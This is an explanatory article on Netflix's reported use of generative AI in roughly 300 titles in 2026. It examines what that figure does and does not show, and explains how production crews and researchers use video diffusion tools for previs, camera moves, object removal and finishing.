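# Netflix's use of generative AI in about 300 productions in 2026

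## How a film or series is made, and where generative AI fits

Netflix (2026) told its shareholders in a letter dated July 16 that roughly 300 of its titles that year had used generative artificial intelligence (GenAI), most heavily in post-production. Sung Q Lee, its senior director of production for Asia-Pacific, gave the same figure on October 10 at the Busan International Film Festival in South Korea but did not list the titles, according to The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* (2026), which drew on The Hollywood Reporter's account. He was speaking at Creative Asia, a workshop for new Asian filmmakers that the festival and Netflix co-host. *Busan film fest, Netflix expand Creative Asia workshop to record scale* (Jhoo, 2026) had listed artificial intelligence among the workshop's subjects.

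GenAI is software that produces new images, video, sound or text after learning patterns from large collections of examples. A title is one film or one series as Netflix lists it, whatever its length, and post-production is everything that happens after filming. Lee said crews use the technology for planning images, set design, editing and visual effects. The letter describes a wider range of uses, from the first concept to delivery. Together, these uses involve nearly every department of a production, and they often have little in common apart from the technology.

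### The stages of a production

The first stage is development, when writers and producers turn an idea, a book or a true story into a script. The producers draw up a budget and a schedule so that a studio or streaming service can decide whether to fund the project. *CinemaWorld* (2026), a research paper on augmented reality that also surveys film tools, lists the general-purpose chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini among the AI tools people use for writing.

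Once the money is in place, a production designer and an art department decide what the world of the story looks like. Concept artists paint locations and creatures, set designers draw plans for the builders, and storyboard artists sketch the scenes shot by shot. For complicated sequences, a separate team makes pre-visualization, or previs, which consists of rough moving images that often resemble an old video game. The director and cinematographer use it to plan camera moves and effects before filming. *PrevizWhiz* (2026) describes an experimental system for making previs. The user arranges a crude three-dimensional scene and adds the characters' movements, and a generative model restyles the result as video. Filmmakers who tried it could set up and revise scenes quickly, but the study also found delays, inconsistent images and fear among filmmakers of being displaced.

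The crew takes the drawings and previs onto the set, and the audience normally never sees them. Images that appear in the released film or episode are final footage. A generated sketch of a street and a generated street on screen are both uses of GenAI, but only the second is final footage.

Filming brings together the largest group of people, including the director, actors, cinematographer, camera and lighting crews, and sound recordists. *Hybrid Cinematography* (2026), a study of generative tools for camera work, describes the day as a loop in which the crew plans a shot, rehearses it, records a take and repeats until the result is good enough to move on. Two of the study's participants reported that crews on tight schedules often move on with a defect in the shot and leave post-production to repair it. The study concerns generative reshooting, in which software used in post-production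 makes a new version of a shot from the recorded one. Its researchers think the technique may make crews willing to leave more uncaptured on the set.

Filmmakers occasionally shoot footage only as a guide. For an animated short, the Korean director Hwang Se-jun filmed two pianists from several angles and gave the footage to Seedance 2.5, a ByteDance video model, as a reference (Chen, 2026, *AI opens new creative possibilities for filmmakers*).

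After each day of an ordinary shoot, the crew hands over the original camera and sound files, written reports, and small files that record the intended colour and framing. Crews used to send this material to a laboratory, but Netflix now has its productions upload it to the company's own system. That system checks the files, extracts their technical data and converts the footage into standard formats for the editing, effects and colour departments, according to InfoQ's *From Camera to Cloud* (2026).

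Editing usually starts during filming. The editor and assistants build scenes from the takes, using smaller copies because the camera files are too large to work with all day. The director, the producers and the commissioning company comment on successive versions until they agree on a cut. The assistants then prepare turnovers, which are packages of picture and sound for the departments that come next. An interviewee in Shift's *Demystifying the VFX Process* explains that visual effects companies often cannot use raw camera files, so a technician converts each effects shot into a format they can use, sometimes at reduced resolution because effects take so long to compute. Netflix's *VFX Best Practices* call for an image at least 3,840 pixels wide, the width of an ultra-high-definition picture.

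Visual effects (VFX) are images that artists create or alter after filming and combine with camera footage. A VFX supervisor directs the work, and specialist companies, called vendors, do most of it. Some effects are conspicuous, such as a dragon or a burning fleet, but many are routine fixes, such as removing a safety wire, or a modern shop sign from a street scene set in 1920. The vendors send preview copies to the editors and finished shots to a finishing facility, where a colourist adjusts them together with the ordinary footage so that the whole film looks consistent.

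The version of Netflix's delivery specifications that it began to enforce in January 2024 requires the source images, the final shots, and the three-dimensional models of the main characters, props and environments. It also requires a report on the status, scope, method and cost of the work on each shot. The section on effects has no entry for AI, but these reports still give Netflix much of the information it would need to compare GenAI with older techniques.

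Work on the sound runs in parallel. Editors clean up the dialogue, other specialists record footsteps and rustling clothes, a composer supplies music, and mixers balance all of it. Netflix also requires a mix with everything except the dialogue, so that a dubbing studio can add new voices later. For titles that Netflix commissions, outside companies in a Netflix programme do the dubbing and the audio description for blind viewers. GenAI is used at this stage too. *CinemaWorld* mentions Flawless AI, a tool that matches an actor's lip movements to dubbed speech. *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026) describes the use of a voice model on *The Brutalist*, which won three Academy Awards in 2025. The film's editor, Dávid Jancsó, recorded himself speaking Hungarian, and the model used the recording to modify the two lead actors' Hungarian accents.

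The last stage is delivery. A Netflix-trained vendor assembles the master, a package containing the finished picture, the soundtracks and a playlist that specifies how they fit together. AI-generated shots are stored in the master as frames, like any other shot. Netflix then checks the picture and sound against its specifications, according to its *How to Deliver*.

### Generative AI and older digital tools

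Film crews have altered images with computers for decades, but GenAI draws the content of an image from patterns in existing material. *Overview of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (Harriot, 2026), an extract from the Visual Effects Society's handbook, contrasts software that learns such patterns and extrapolates from them with software that follows hand-crafted rules. Engineers convert a very large number of pictures into numbers, and during training the model learns regularities in edges, textures and colours, such as how wet stone reflects a lamp. A user then supplies a description or a reference image, and the model computes a new picture that fits both the request and the patterns. Video models do the same for a series of frames that must be consistent with one another.

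With computer-generated imagery (CGI), which Hannan traces back to the 1970s, artists who want an army on a hillside build a soldier as a three-dimensional model, paint its surfaces, give it a skeleton, animate a few marches and place the lights. The software then calculates how the scene looks from the camera's position. It may copy the soldier ten thousand times and vary the copies, but it follows rules that somebody wrote, and an artist can open the file and change one helmet. With GenAI, the same artist might describe the army, or supply a photograph and a rough layout, and the model fills in helmets that nobody designed. Correcting one helmet may mean regenerating all or part of the shot.

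A third family of tools is harder to classify because it also relies on machine learning, in which software extracts patterns from examples. The usual example is automatic masking. Putting a new background behind an actor requires tracing the actor's outline in every frame, a tedious job called rotoscoping that a trained model can do. The model produces a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the actor and adds nothing to the picture. Hannan notes that the makers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, released in March 2022, automated rotoscoping with technology from the company Runway. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and the film largely escaped scrutiny for its use of AI. Noise removal, which takes the speckle out of dark footage, is similar. A learned version estimates how each pixel would look without the speckle and stays close to what the camera recorded.

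In practice, the categories overlap. Harriot describes inpainting, in which a model regenerates a chosen part of an image, and recommends it for removing stray equipment or crew members from a shot. Artists used to do that by copying pixels from elsewhere in the frame. The purpose is the same and the viewer would see no difference, but the patch of wall that replaces a microphone is now generated content. Outpainting extends a picture past its original edges, which an editor may want just to reframe a shot. Even noise removal becomes generative if the model adds skin texture that the camera didn't record. Vendors also increasingly build AI into CGI, for example to clean up an actor's recorded movements before applying them to a digital character.

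An early reviewer of the comedy *Stop! That! Train!* thought that some shots looked like AI and said that the credits named an effects company called Acme AI. According to Hannan, the director, Adam Shankman, answered that there were "ZERO shots conceived by AI" and that human hands had made every shot. A person can conceive a shot, however, while a model computes many of its pixels. Anyone counting AI titles therefore has to decide whether to count a title that used AI to erase a microphone together with one that used it to generate a battlefield.

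### Who makes a Netflix title

A film with the Netflix logo may have been made by Netflix or by another company. Netflix describes itself as a producer and distributor in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. It contracts with third parties to develop and produce original programming, and it is also expanding its own studio operations.

In a typical commission, Netflix agrees to finance a project, and an outside company hires the cast and crew, runs the shoot and delivers the master. Such a company or crew is called a production partner. Netflix's *Production Management* describes a Netflix team that oversees production, and its *Post Production Management* describes another that works with producers from preparation through delivery. When Netflix produces a project itself, it directly bears the production costs and the risk that the project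 is never completed.

Outside studios also supply some Netflix-branded series. What's on Netflix, a trade site, gives the examples of *The Sandman*, from Warner Bros., and *The Umbrella Academy*, from NBCUniversal. Netflix also buys finished work. It bought exclusive distribution rights to *Train Dreams* for 20 years after the film's makers had funded it and shown it at the Sundance festival, according to What's on Netflix's *Why Netflix Originals Leave Netflix & The Different Types of Netflix Original*. Netflix puts its branding on titles that it produces or holds exclusively, and separately licenses others, some only for certain countries or a limited time.

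These arrangements affect what Netflix can know and control. In its July letter, Netflix attributes the growth in GenAI to "our creative partners" without defining the phrase. This seems to mean that people outside Netflix operate many of the tools, and that the company has to learn about them through its staff on the project, its contracts and its delivery paperwork. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* notes that the company's published GenAI guidance also covers partners' vendors, so an effects house with no direct Netflix contract can still fall under it. A film that Netflix buys complete is harder to oversee, since its makers may have done all the work before Netflix had any say.

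### Shareholder letters and earnings calls

Netflix publishes a letter to its shareholders with its results every quarter, in which management reports revenue, profit and forecasts and makes the case for its strategy. One paragraph of the July letter covered GenAI in production, between passages on helping members find something to watch and on advertising. The financial statements attached to the letter were unaudited, but they follow accounting rules that also apply to other companies, and auditors examine the full year's accounts. No accounting rule defines a "GenAI workflow", Netflix's phrase for a production process that uses the technology, so the count of titles depends on Netflix's own definition.

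An earnings call is the live session in which executives discuss the results. Netflix holds its call as a video interview on YouTube on the day the letter comes out. Sell-side analysts, who work for banks and brokerages and advise investors on which shares to buy, submit the questions. Spencer Wang, a vice president of finance, puts them to his colleagues, who in July were the co-chief executives, Greg Peters and Ted Sarandos, and the finance chief, Spence Neumann. In the transcript of the January call (Netflix, 2026), Wang reads out a question from Steve Cahall of Wells Fargo about which kinds of programming would receive the most additional investment.

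## What the figure of 300 titles counts

The written source of the figure is one sentence in the July 16 letter. It begins, "In 2026, GenAI workflows have been used in roughly 300 of our titles", and Netflix goes on to say that the work is most concentrated in post-production. Netflix attached no table, footnote or definition to the number, although a footnote in the letter explains how the company calculates a "view".

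Ted Sarandos repeated the figure on the earnings call that day. Sean Diffley of Morgan Stanley had asked what Netflix had learned from buying InterPositive, a maker of AI film tools, and whether the savings might shrink its content budget. According to Netflix's transcript (2026), Sarandos first said that GenAI was starting to have an impact on "hundreds of our productions". He then referred to the letter and said that GenAI workflows "now have been used in roughly 300 of our titles". The transcript is machine-made and prints most answers twice. The other version of this answer has "have now been used", and neither version includes a year.

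The record of what Sung Q Lee said in Busan on October 10 is less complete. The A.V. Club quotes him directly on the stages at which crews use AI, but quotes only the words "about 300" from his statement about the number. The surrounding words are the reporter's, and they caused much of the later confusion about what the figure means.

### The panel in Busan

Lee spoke at Creative Asia, a workshop. Netflix developed its programme with the festival, the Asian Film Commissions Network and the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the large American studios, according to Netflix's September press release *Creative Asia Returns to BIFF*. 남 (2026), in *BIFF #6호 [화보] 단 하루 열리는 영화 학교, 넷플릭스 크리에이티브 아시아!*, a report for the Korean film magazine Cine21, describes a long queue early in the morning outside the convention hall of Dongseo University's Centum Campus. The day ran from ten until five,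 with three masterclasses, three industry talks and two workshops.

Netflix (2025) recorded that Lee led a panel on production innovation at the previous year's Creative Asia, and gave his territory as Asia-Pacific excluding India. The 300 titles are almost certainly a worldwide count, though, because the number matches the one in Netflix's letter, which gave examples from India, Brazil and the United States. Anyone who saw the figure only in coverage of a Korean festival could easily take it for a count of Asian productions.

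The number does not seem to have been the event's main message. *넷플릭스, 부산국제영화제서 K콘텐츠 성공 비결 공유* (홍, 2026), a ZDNet Korea article based on Netflix's October 12 announcement, reports that more than 400 emerging filmmakers took part. It describes a talk on AI with the Korean director Kang Yun-sung and Kimball Thurston, chief technology officer of the effects company Wētā FX. They said that AI makes production more efficient and takes over repetitive work, but that emotion still needs human involvement. The article mentions neither the 300 titles nor Lee, although The A.V. Club places Kang on stage with Lee.

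After the AI panel that Netflix and the Motion Picture Association hosted, Shackleton (2026) also wrote in *BUSAN 2026*, an industry newsletter, that she was struck by how much the messaging had changed since the previous year. She headed the passage "We Still Need Humans".

The figure was nevertheless reported as new. ANMTV's *Netflix revela uso de inteligência artificial em cerca de 300 títulos*, published in Brazil on October 13, describes Netflix as "revealing" a number that had been in a public letter for three months.

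### Roughly, almost and more than

The letter and the call both used "roughly 300", and Lee said "about 300". Some reports changed this to "more than 300", while 15min's Lithuanian article *„Netflix“ atskleidė dirbtinio intelekto naudojimo mastą* has "almost 300 films".

Headlines that say "more than 300" or "almost 300" imply a minimum or a maximum that Netflix did not give. If the company rounded to the nearest ten, the true count is between 295 and 304, and if it rounded to the nearest hundred, between 250 and 349. The difference between the two headlines is small, although "more than 300" can make the October figure look like an increase on July's.

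The change from "titles" to "films" is a plainer error, since one of the letter's examples, *The American Experiment*, is a documentary series.

Other rewordings are subtler. Washenko's (2026) headline, *Netflix says it's already used AI in 'roughly 300' titles this year*, keeps the number and the period but makes Netflix the user and drops "generative". In the letter, the growing use is by the company's "creative partners". Netflix has also used other kinds of AI for years, for example to recommend titles, so a count of every title it has used any kind of AI on would be much larger.

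Netflix's phrase "largest concentration" means that post-production had a larger share of the work than any other stage, but not necessarily more than half. The phrase would be accurate if post-production accounted for 40 per cent of the work, and planning, design and filming for 20 per cent each. A summary attached to *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026) says that most of the work occurred in post-production, which is a natural reading of Netflix's wording but goes further than it.

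### This year or the past few years

Netflix tied the number to 2026 in the letter, but Sarandos gave no year. The A.V. Club wrote that about 300 offerings had reached the service "in the past few years", a phrase that was not part of its direct quotation from Lee. The rate of adoption depends on the period. Three hundred titles in six and a half months is about eleven a week, while 300 over three years is about two a week.

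The letter is the best evidence for the period. It is a prepared document, its sentence about the figure begins with the year, and Sarandos was explicitly summarising it when he left the year out. His version is also compatible with the letter, because if productions used GenAI on roughly 300 titles in 2026 alone, the total for all years must be at least that high. The same reasoning counts against "the past few years", since a total of only 300 over several years would leave almost no room for any use before 2026. Lee may have said something about earlier years that the article compressed, but his quoted words do not support the longer period.

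The letter also does not show whether Netflix counted titles by when the technology was used or by when they were released. The phrase "In 2026" is attached to the use of the technology. Read literally, it includes a film whose crew made generated previs in March 2026, even if the film comes out in 2027. A series released in January 2026 might not count if its vendors finished their generated shots the previous autumn. Netflix may instead have counted by release date, which is the more familiar way to describe a year's titles.

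If the figure covers 2026 up to the date of the letter, July 16, a constant pace would bring it from 300 titles to about 430 by October 10. If the count stopped at the end of June, when the quarter closed, the projection is about 470. Netflix described the use of GenAI as "scaling quickly", which suggests that the pace was increasing.

Rounding does not easily explain the gap. Even if the July number was as low as 250, the same pace would give about 360 by October 10, which few people would call "about 300".

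The most likely explanation is that Lee repeated the last figure his company had published. Netflix released its second-quarter letter 16 days after the quarter ended. On the same timetable, the third-quarter letter would have come out about a week after Lee's talk, so the July count was still the latest public figure when he spoke. Executives of listed companies also have good reason not to announce new numbers at a festival shortly before results. If so, the unchanged figure doesn't show whether adoption slowed over the summer.

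The 300 could also be a count of every title on the 2026 schedule whose makers had used GenAI or intended to, rather than a running total. Netflix plans its releases long in advance, so such a count would be nearly complete by July and would change little by October. The phrase "have been used" fits this reading poorly because it refers to work already done, but a company describing its annual slate might use it loosely.

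### Whether Lee said that viewers had already watched AI-generated content

The A.V. Club's headline, "You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec", is the outlet's paraphrase, and nothing it quotes Lee as saying amounts to that. He listed areas where crews use AI and gave the number of titles. The article's closing remark that Lee "let slip" that the technology was seeping into what people watch without their knowledge is also a paraphrase.

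The article makes three claims. According to its subheading, some 300 productions "have already employed" the technology, which is close to what Netflix wrote in July. In the body, about 300 offerings have already arrived on the service, which adds that all of them have been released. The headline adds that what viewers saw in them was AI-generated. The figure of 300 is not evidence for either addition. A title in post-production may not have been released, and a title can use GenAI for set-dressing concepts and contain no generated image.

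The headline's claim is true of some titles. On the July call, Sarandos said that *The American Experiment* had just been released and contained 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, Netflix's phrase for footage made or altered with AI, so anyone who watched the whole series has seen some. Netflix has confirmed the claim for a handful of named titles, but the headline applies it to all 300.

### What earns a title a place in the count

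Netflix is not known to have published a minimum amount of use for a title to be counted. Taken literally, the figure includes any title with a GenAI workflow in at least one step of its production, and each title counts once however much it used the technology.

It is also unclear which production steps count. The range in the letter, from first concept to delivery, could include anything from a writer's research with a chatbot to dubbed dialogue. If dubbing counts, a single automated dubbing process could add many titles to the count without changing their images. Some productions might also report older machine-learning tools, such as automatic masking, as GenAI, while others might not.

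Netflix also did not say how many minutes of AI-enhanced footage the 300 titles contain. The only such measurement Sarandos gave on the call was the 17 minutes in *The American Experiment*, and he presumably chose a striking case. What Netflix wrote is consistent with very different totals. A hypothetical average of 17 minutes per title would give 85 hours, an average of one minute would give five hours, and an average of ten seconds would give 50 minutes.

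Netflix has not divided the 300 into titles with generated final footage and titles that used the technology only for planning. The remark about post-production describes where the work was concentrated, not how many titles it involved. Vendors make most of the altered images that reach the screen during post-production, but a few titles with many effects shots could account for most of the work while the majority used GenAI only for sketches. Post-production also includes material that the audience never sees, such as a temporary effect that an editor uses in a scene until the vendor delivers the real one.

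The spoken descriptions focus on planning. Sarandos's examples of what filmmakers do with the tools today were set references, previs, visual effects, sequence preparation and shot planning. Three of the five areas on Lee's list (pre-visualization, production design and set-dressing concepts) involve work done before filming. These lists don't show how common each use is, but they give reason to doubt that all or nearly all of the 300 titles contain generated images.

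The phrase "our titles" most naturally means films and series that Netflix commissioned or produced, since those are the projects whose methods it can track. In a footnote to the letter, however, Netflix uses "our top titles" for its weekly Top 10 lists, which can include programmes made for other companies. One example in the letter is *Secret Story*, from the French broadcaster TF1, which had reached the Top 10 in France. If the figure of 300 includes licensed programmes, Netflix would have had to ask their makers about methods they may have had no duty to record.

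Unreleased titles are harder to rule out. Crews make previs and concept art many months before a title is released, so any count based on when the work took place will include some titles that nobody outside the production has seen. Without a list of titles, outsiders cannot remove these, check for double counting or find out whether two seasons of one series count once or twice. Sarandos's phrase "hundreds of our productions" adds to the uncertainty about seasons, because each season of a series is usually a separate production.

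### What share of Netflix's titles this is

Three hundred titles could be a large share of what Netflix makes but a small share of what it offers.

The figure of 300 could be compared with Netflix's original releases or with everything people watch on the service. Variety counted 371 original series and films that Netflix released in 2019, and 300 would be 81 per cent of that. Netflix's first viewing report, which covered January to June 2023, listed more than 18,000 original and licensed titles that had each been watched for over 50,000 hours, and 300 is less than 1.7 per cent of that total.

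Both totals predate the 300 titles, so the percentages show how much the two comparisons differ but are not estimates for 2026. The table adds a round total of 1,000 for illustration, and two hypothetical cases in which only 200 or 100 of the titles meet a stricter test, such as having been released or containing generated final footage.

| Total used for comparison | 300 titles | 200 titles | 100 titles |
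|---|---|---|---|
| 371 originals released in 2019 | 81% | 54% | 27% |
| 1,000 titles (illustration) | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 18,000 titles in the viewing report for early 2023 | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

The largest percentage in the table is about 145 times the smallest, although all of them are based on the same statement by Netflix. Most of the difference comes from the choice of total with which the 300 titles are compared. The definition of "used" also matters. The share of original releases that used GenAI could be reported as four-fifths or, under a stricter test, about a quarter.

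At the pace of the first half of the year, 300 titles by mid-July would become about 555 by the end of December, far more than all the originals Netflix released in 2019. Either Netflix now releases many more originals than it did then, or the 300 include titles that are not originals released in 2026, such as unfinished or licensed ones, or both. For a fair percentage, both numbers would have to cover the same period and the same kinds of title.

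The viewing report lists each season of a series separately, so a series with five seasons takes up five lines but may be only one of the 300 titles. It also includes many films and programmes made long before GenAI existed, which lower the percentage of titles that used it. The report is therefore a reasonable basis for estimating how much of the catalogue used GenAI in production, but a poor one for judging how common the technology is in new productions.

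Neither comparison shows what share of viewing the 300 titles account for. People watched more than 97 billion hours of Netflix in the first half of 2026, spread very unevenly across titles. Shares of spending and viewing can also differ widely. On the July call, co-chief executive Greg Peters gave the example that Netflix expected live programming to take 5 per cent of its 2026 content budget and supply 1 per cent of viewing hours, while animated series and children's and family television would take the same share of the budget and supply 8 per cent. The 300 titles could account for a far larger share of viewing than of titles if they include several of the year's biggest hits, or a far smaller share if they are mostly minor releases.

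## How generative AI is used, from planning to finished shots

Sarandos and Lee listed some uses that produce pictures for the crew and others that produce pictures for the audience. Both rely on much the same software, but pictures for the audience have to be more exact. A visual effects supervisor can't approve a finished shot with a crooked door, even though a production designer can work from a sketch with one.

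### Planning images

A set reference starts with material the art department already has, such as a script page, location photographs or a pencil sketch. The designer writes a short description, attaches some of those pictures and has an image model produce photorealistic variations. The designer discards most of them, changes the description and tries again. The director can then react to a picture rather than a written description. The pictures have no measurements, and a generated room may have a staircase that leads nowhere or a window too wide for its wall, so set designers still draw plans to scale before construction starts.

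A designer can develop concepts for set dressing, meaning the furniture, curtains and small objects in a room, from a photograph of the empty set. The designer marks an area and describes what should go there, such as a 1970s sideboard. The model fills in that area and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. The set decorator then uses the image, which does not appear on screen, as a guide to what to rent, buy or build.

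In its shareholder letter of October 2025, Netflix said that the producers of *Billionaires' Bunker*, a Spanish drama about rich families in a luxury underground shelter, used GenAI tools before filming to picture costumes and sets. The technique suits this setting because few such shelters exist, so a designer has to invent nearly everything in them. Costume and set designs are closer to concept art than to previs, which uses rough moving images, although people often describe this case as previs. Netflix is not known to have published the generated designs, so outsiders cannot compare them with the finished sets.

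For moving previs, the user typically supplies a still image and a description of the action and the camera move, and the model returns a clip of a few seconds. It is hard to specify in words where people stand and when they move. Chen reports that the Korean director Park Sin-woo found that text alone could not reliably produce the choreography he wanted for a rooftop fight in an independent short. His team built digital sets of Seoul's Yeouido district in Blender, a 3D modelling program, and used them to guide the video model Kling AI. Real actors supplied references for faces, expressions and movements. Previs teams already make simple digital sets like these to plan shots, but in Park's film the sets also guided the final images.

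Shot planning can also reduce how much a model has to generate later without footage to work from. *Hybrid Cinematography* describes a system for crews who intend to generate a new camera move from recorded footage. The system combines the video with estimates of depth and camera position, and with masks that separate the performers from the background. The user chooses a new camera path and its timing, then checks how much of the planned view the recorded footage supports before generating anything. If the new path shows a side of the room that no camera recorded, the model will fill it with generated imagery. A crew that discovers the gap on the day of the shoot can film the missing wall in a few minutes. A crew that discovers it in post-production has to use a generated wall, change the path or shoot again.

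Sarandos's list also included preparing effects sequences, a step between planning and finished shots. A supervisor may generate a rough version of each shot so that the editor can judge its length and the vendors can estimate the work. A director who has watched a rough version for two months often wants the finished shot to resemble it.

### From a filmed plate to a generated clip

Netflix is not known to have published a complete account of how artists made any shot in the 300 titles, but researchers at Netflix and its effects company, Eyeline, have published methods for several of the hardest steps. These methods use video diffusion, in which a model gradually turns random noise into moving pictures. To illustrate the order of the work, suppose a crew has filmed an actor walking past a stadium stand that holds 50 extras, and the director wants the stand to look full.

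An artist selects the exact frames from the filmed footage, which effects artists call the plate, and converts them to a format the model accepts. The artist also makes masks for the empty seats and for the actor who passes in front of them. Tracking software works out how the camera moved.

The artist then writes a text prompt, which might describe the crowd, its clothes and the weather. Because the prompt leaves many details open, the artist may also complete a single frame as a still picture to use as a reference before generating the shot. Burgert, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this approach for editing in *Go-with-the-Flow*. The user alters the first frame of a clip, and the model carries the change through the remaining frames while keeping the original movement.

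Many video models work on a compressed version of the video. In CogVideoX, the openly available model that Burgert and colleagues adapted, each position in the compressed version covers 8 by 8 pixels across four frames. Training begins with a real clip, *X*, in compressed form. The software mixes it with random noise, *ε*, and the model learns to recover the clip.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vista4D*, used a common form of this training called flow matching. At stage *t*, between 0 and 1, the mixture is

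*tX* + (1 − *t*)*ε*

and the model learns to predict *X* − *ε*, the direction that leads from the noise to the clip. To generate a new clip, the software starts from pure noise at *t* = 0. The model predicts a direction, the software moves a short way along it, and the two steps repeat until *t* reaches 1. A decoder then converts the result into pixels.

The prompt and reference pictures influence every prediction, which is why the noise turns into the football crowd the artist asked for. Different starting noise gives a different crowd, so the artist can generate several versions and choose among them.

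### Controlling movement and the camera

Burgert and colleagues control movement through the noise. Their software measures the optical flow of a reference clip, which is how far and in which direction each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next, and moves the noise pattern in the same way. When an object comes towards the camera, one noise value spreads over several pixels, and when it recedes, several values merge. The software rescales the values so that each frame, taken alone, still has the statistics of ordinary random noise. The trained model then generates an object that follows the pattern from frame to frame. Users can take the movement from another video, or cut out a shape in a still picture and drag it along a path.

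The researchers left CogVideoX's design unchanged and trained it further on this kind of noise, using four million clips of at least 720 by 480 pixels. Speed mattered because the software had to prepare noise for every clip. The algorithm took 2.14 milliseconds on noise of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, about 26 times faster than the earlier method it built on.

A setting called *γ* determines how strictly the result follows the reference movement. The software mixes the moving noise, *Q*, with fresh random noise, *ζ*:

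*Q*(new) = [(1 − *γ*)*Q* + *γζ*] / √[(1 − *γ*)² + *γ*²]

The divisor keeps the overall strength of the noise constant. The moving pattern dominates when *γ* is 0.2, and little of it remains at 0.9. The researchers tested the setting on DAVIS, a standard collection of research videos, by tracking objects in the original and generated clips and measuring how much the tracked areas overlapped. The overlap was 0.52 for unmodified CogVideoX, which had only a first frame and a text prompt, and 0.74 with *γ* at 0.5. It was no higher at 0.2, and it fell to 0.50 at 0.9. Setting *γ* to 0.5 therefore gave all the measured benefit and left the model some room to correct a clumsy instruction.

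Forty people also compared Go-with-the-Flow with rival methods. They chose it in 82 per cent of the comparisons for dragged objects and 90 per cent of those for a camera circling an object.

Moving the camera after the shoot poses an extra problem because a new viewpoint exposes surfaces the original lens never recorded. Software by Lin and colleagues first rebuilds the scene as a cloud of coloured points in space, estimating how far each pixel is from the camera. It separates moving elements, such as the actor, from still ones and keeps the still points available in every frame, so a wall filmed only at the start of the shot remains in the cloud when the new camera turns back towards it.

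The user sets the new camera path, and the software draws the cloud as seen from there. The drawing has holes and smears because the distance estimates are imperfect. The model uses the drawing, the original footage and the new camera positions to generate a clean clip. Earlier systems trained on almost flawless drawings and performed badly on real ones. Lin and colleagues trained theirs on flawed drawings as well, so it learned to correct the errors.

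Researchers tested Vista4D on 110 combinations of a video and a new camera path. On a measure of how far details had shifted from their proper place, it had an error of 7.5, while the best of five rivals had 13.0. It followed the requested camera path only slightly better, with a rotation error of 4.65 against 4.75.

Forty-two participants then compared all six methods on 30 of the combinations. They chose Vista4D 67 per cent of the time for preserving the original content, 68 per cent for camera accuracy and 77 per cent for overall quality. Random choice would have given each method 17 per cent. The study compared only research systems and did not test whether any of the clips was good enough for a film.

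The point cloud can also include extra footage of the surroundings, so the model has less to generate. This is one reason for a crew to film a set from several sides. Users can also edit the point cloud to delete, duplicate or insert figures. Lin and colleagues put a rhinoceros that had stood in dappled sunlight into an overcast funeral procession, and the model blended the two kinds of light. In the stadium example, an artist could copy some of the 50 filmed extras into the empty seats.

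Removing an object from a shot can be harder than adding one. Older software could paint over an object and its shadow but ignored its physical effects, so a pillow might stay squashed after the weight on it had disappeared. *VOID* (Motamed, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix system that also corrects these effects. The user clicks on the object, and a vision-language model, which interprets images and responds in text, lists what removing it would affect and marks where those things would end up. A video model then receives a mask that distinguishes the object, the affected areas, where the two overlap, and everything that should stay the same. For training, the researchers simulated about 6,400 pairs of clips, each pair showing a scene with and without an object.

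Twenty-five participants each judged five edits of real footage. They chose VOID's version 64.8 per cent of the time, and Runway's commercial system came second with 18.4 per cent. With only 125 choices, the percentages are approximate, but VOID's lead is too wide to be due to chance. A film artist could use such a tool to remove a stagehand who is holding a prop and make the prop fall as it would if no one were holding it.

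### Compositing, resolution and colour

A generated clip usually needs further work before it can go into a film. The model rebuilds the entire frame from a compressed version, so it can slightly alter areas that should stay the same, including an actor's face. If the model was used to add a crowd behind an actor, a compositor, the artist who combines the parts of a picture, can take only the crowd from the generated clip, place it over the original footage and put the filmed actor back in front. The crowd's blur, grain and lens distortion have to match the footage, or the crowd will look flat and fake.

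A clip of 1,280 by 720 pixels also has to be enlarged, because Netflix asks for frames at least 3,840 pixels wide. A frame of 3,840 by 2,160 has nine times as many pixels as the clip, so software has to estimate eight of every nine. A generative upscaler adds plausible texture, but if it treats every frame separately, the texture changes each time and seems to crawl over the surface.

Burgert and colleagues tested noise that moves with the picture on 43 clips, which they enlarged from 64 by 64 to 256 by 256 pixels. A measure of unwanted change between frames was 234 with fresh noise in every frame and 152 with the moving noise. Repeating the same noise in every frame gave 164, so most of the improvement came from keeping the noise consistent. The frames in the test were far smaller than those in a film.

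The artist then matches the generated crowd to the brightness, contrast and tint of the plate before the shot goes to the colourist. Many video models produce 8-bit files, which have 256 levels for each primary colour, while cinema cameras commonly record at least 1,024. Colourists need the extra levels to brighten a dark scene or make a high-dynamic-range version. If they adjust an 8-bit sky too much, its gradient breaks into visible bands.

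Finally, a visual effects supervisor reviews the shot in motion and frame by frame. Typical faults would be a spectator with three arms or a flag that blows against the wind. The artist can paint out a small fault by hand, regenerate one part of the picture or start again with different noise.

### Where the models break down

Flicker was one of the most obvious faults of early AI video. It arose because people used image models to make clips one frame at a time, starting each frame from different random noise. Video models generate the frames of a short clip together, which has largely eliminated flicker within a clip. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, CogVideoX, a model from 2024, scored 0.92 out of 1 for steadiness, and adding their motion control raised the score only to 0.93.

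Unwanted changes in an object's shape have been harder to fix. Motamed and colleagues found that objects in free fall or on a new path could bend and stretch in VOID's output. To reduce this, they ran the model a second time with noise that followed the movement from the first run, as in Go-with-the-Flow. This kept objects such as a falling guitar and a thrown ball more rigid. The researchers attributed the problem partly to their base model, which is fairly small at five billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), so larger models may need less correction.

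Faces are a special case because viewers notice tiny changes in them. *Virtually Being* (Xu, Xian and colleagues, 2025) said that researchers had barely explored how to keep a person looking like the same person while the camera moves around them. Its method, developed partly at Eyeline, records a performer from many angles and trains the model further on those recordings, so that it has examples of the profile as well as the front. A production can do this with a living actor who agrees to come to a capture studio, but not with a historical figure who survives in one photograph.

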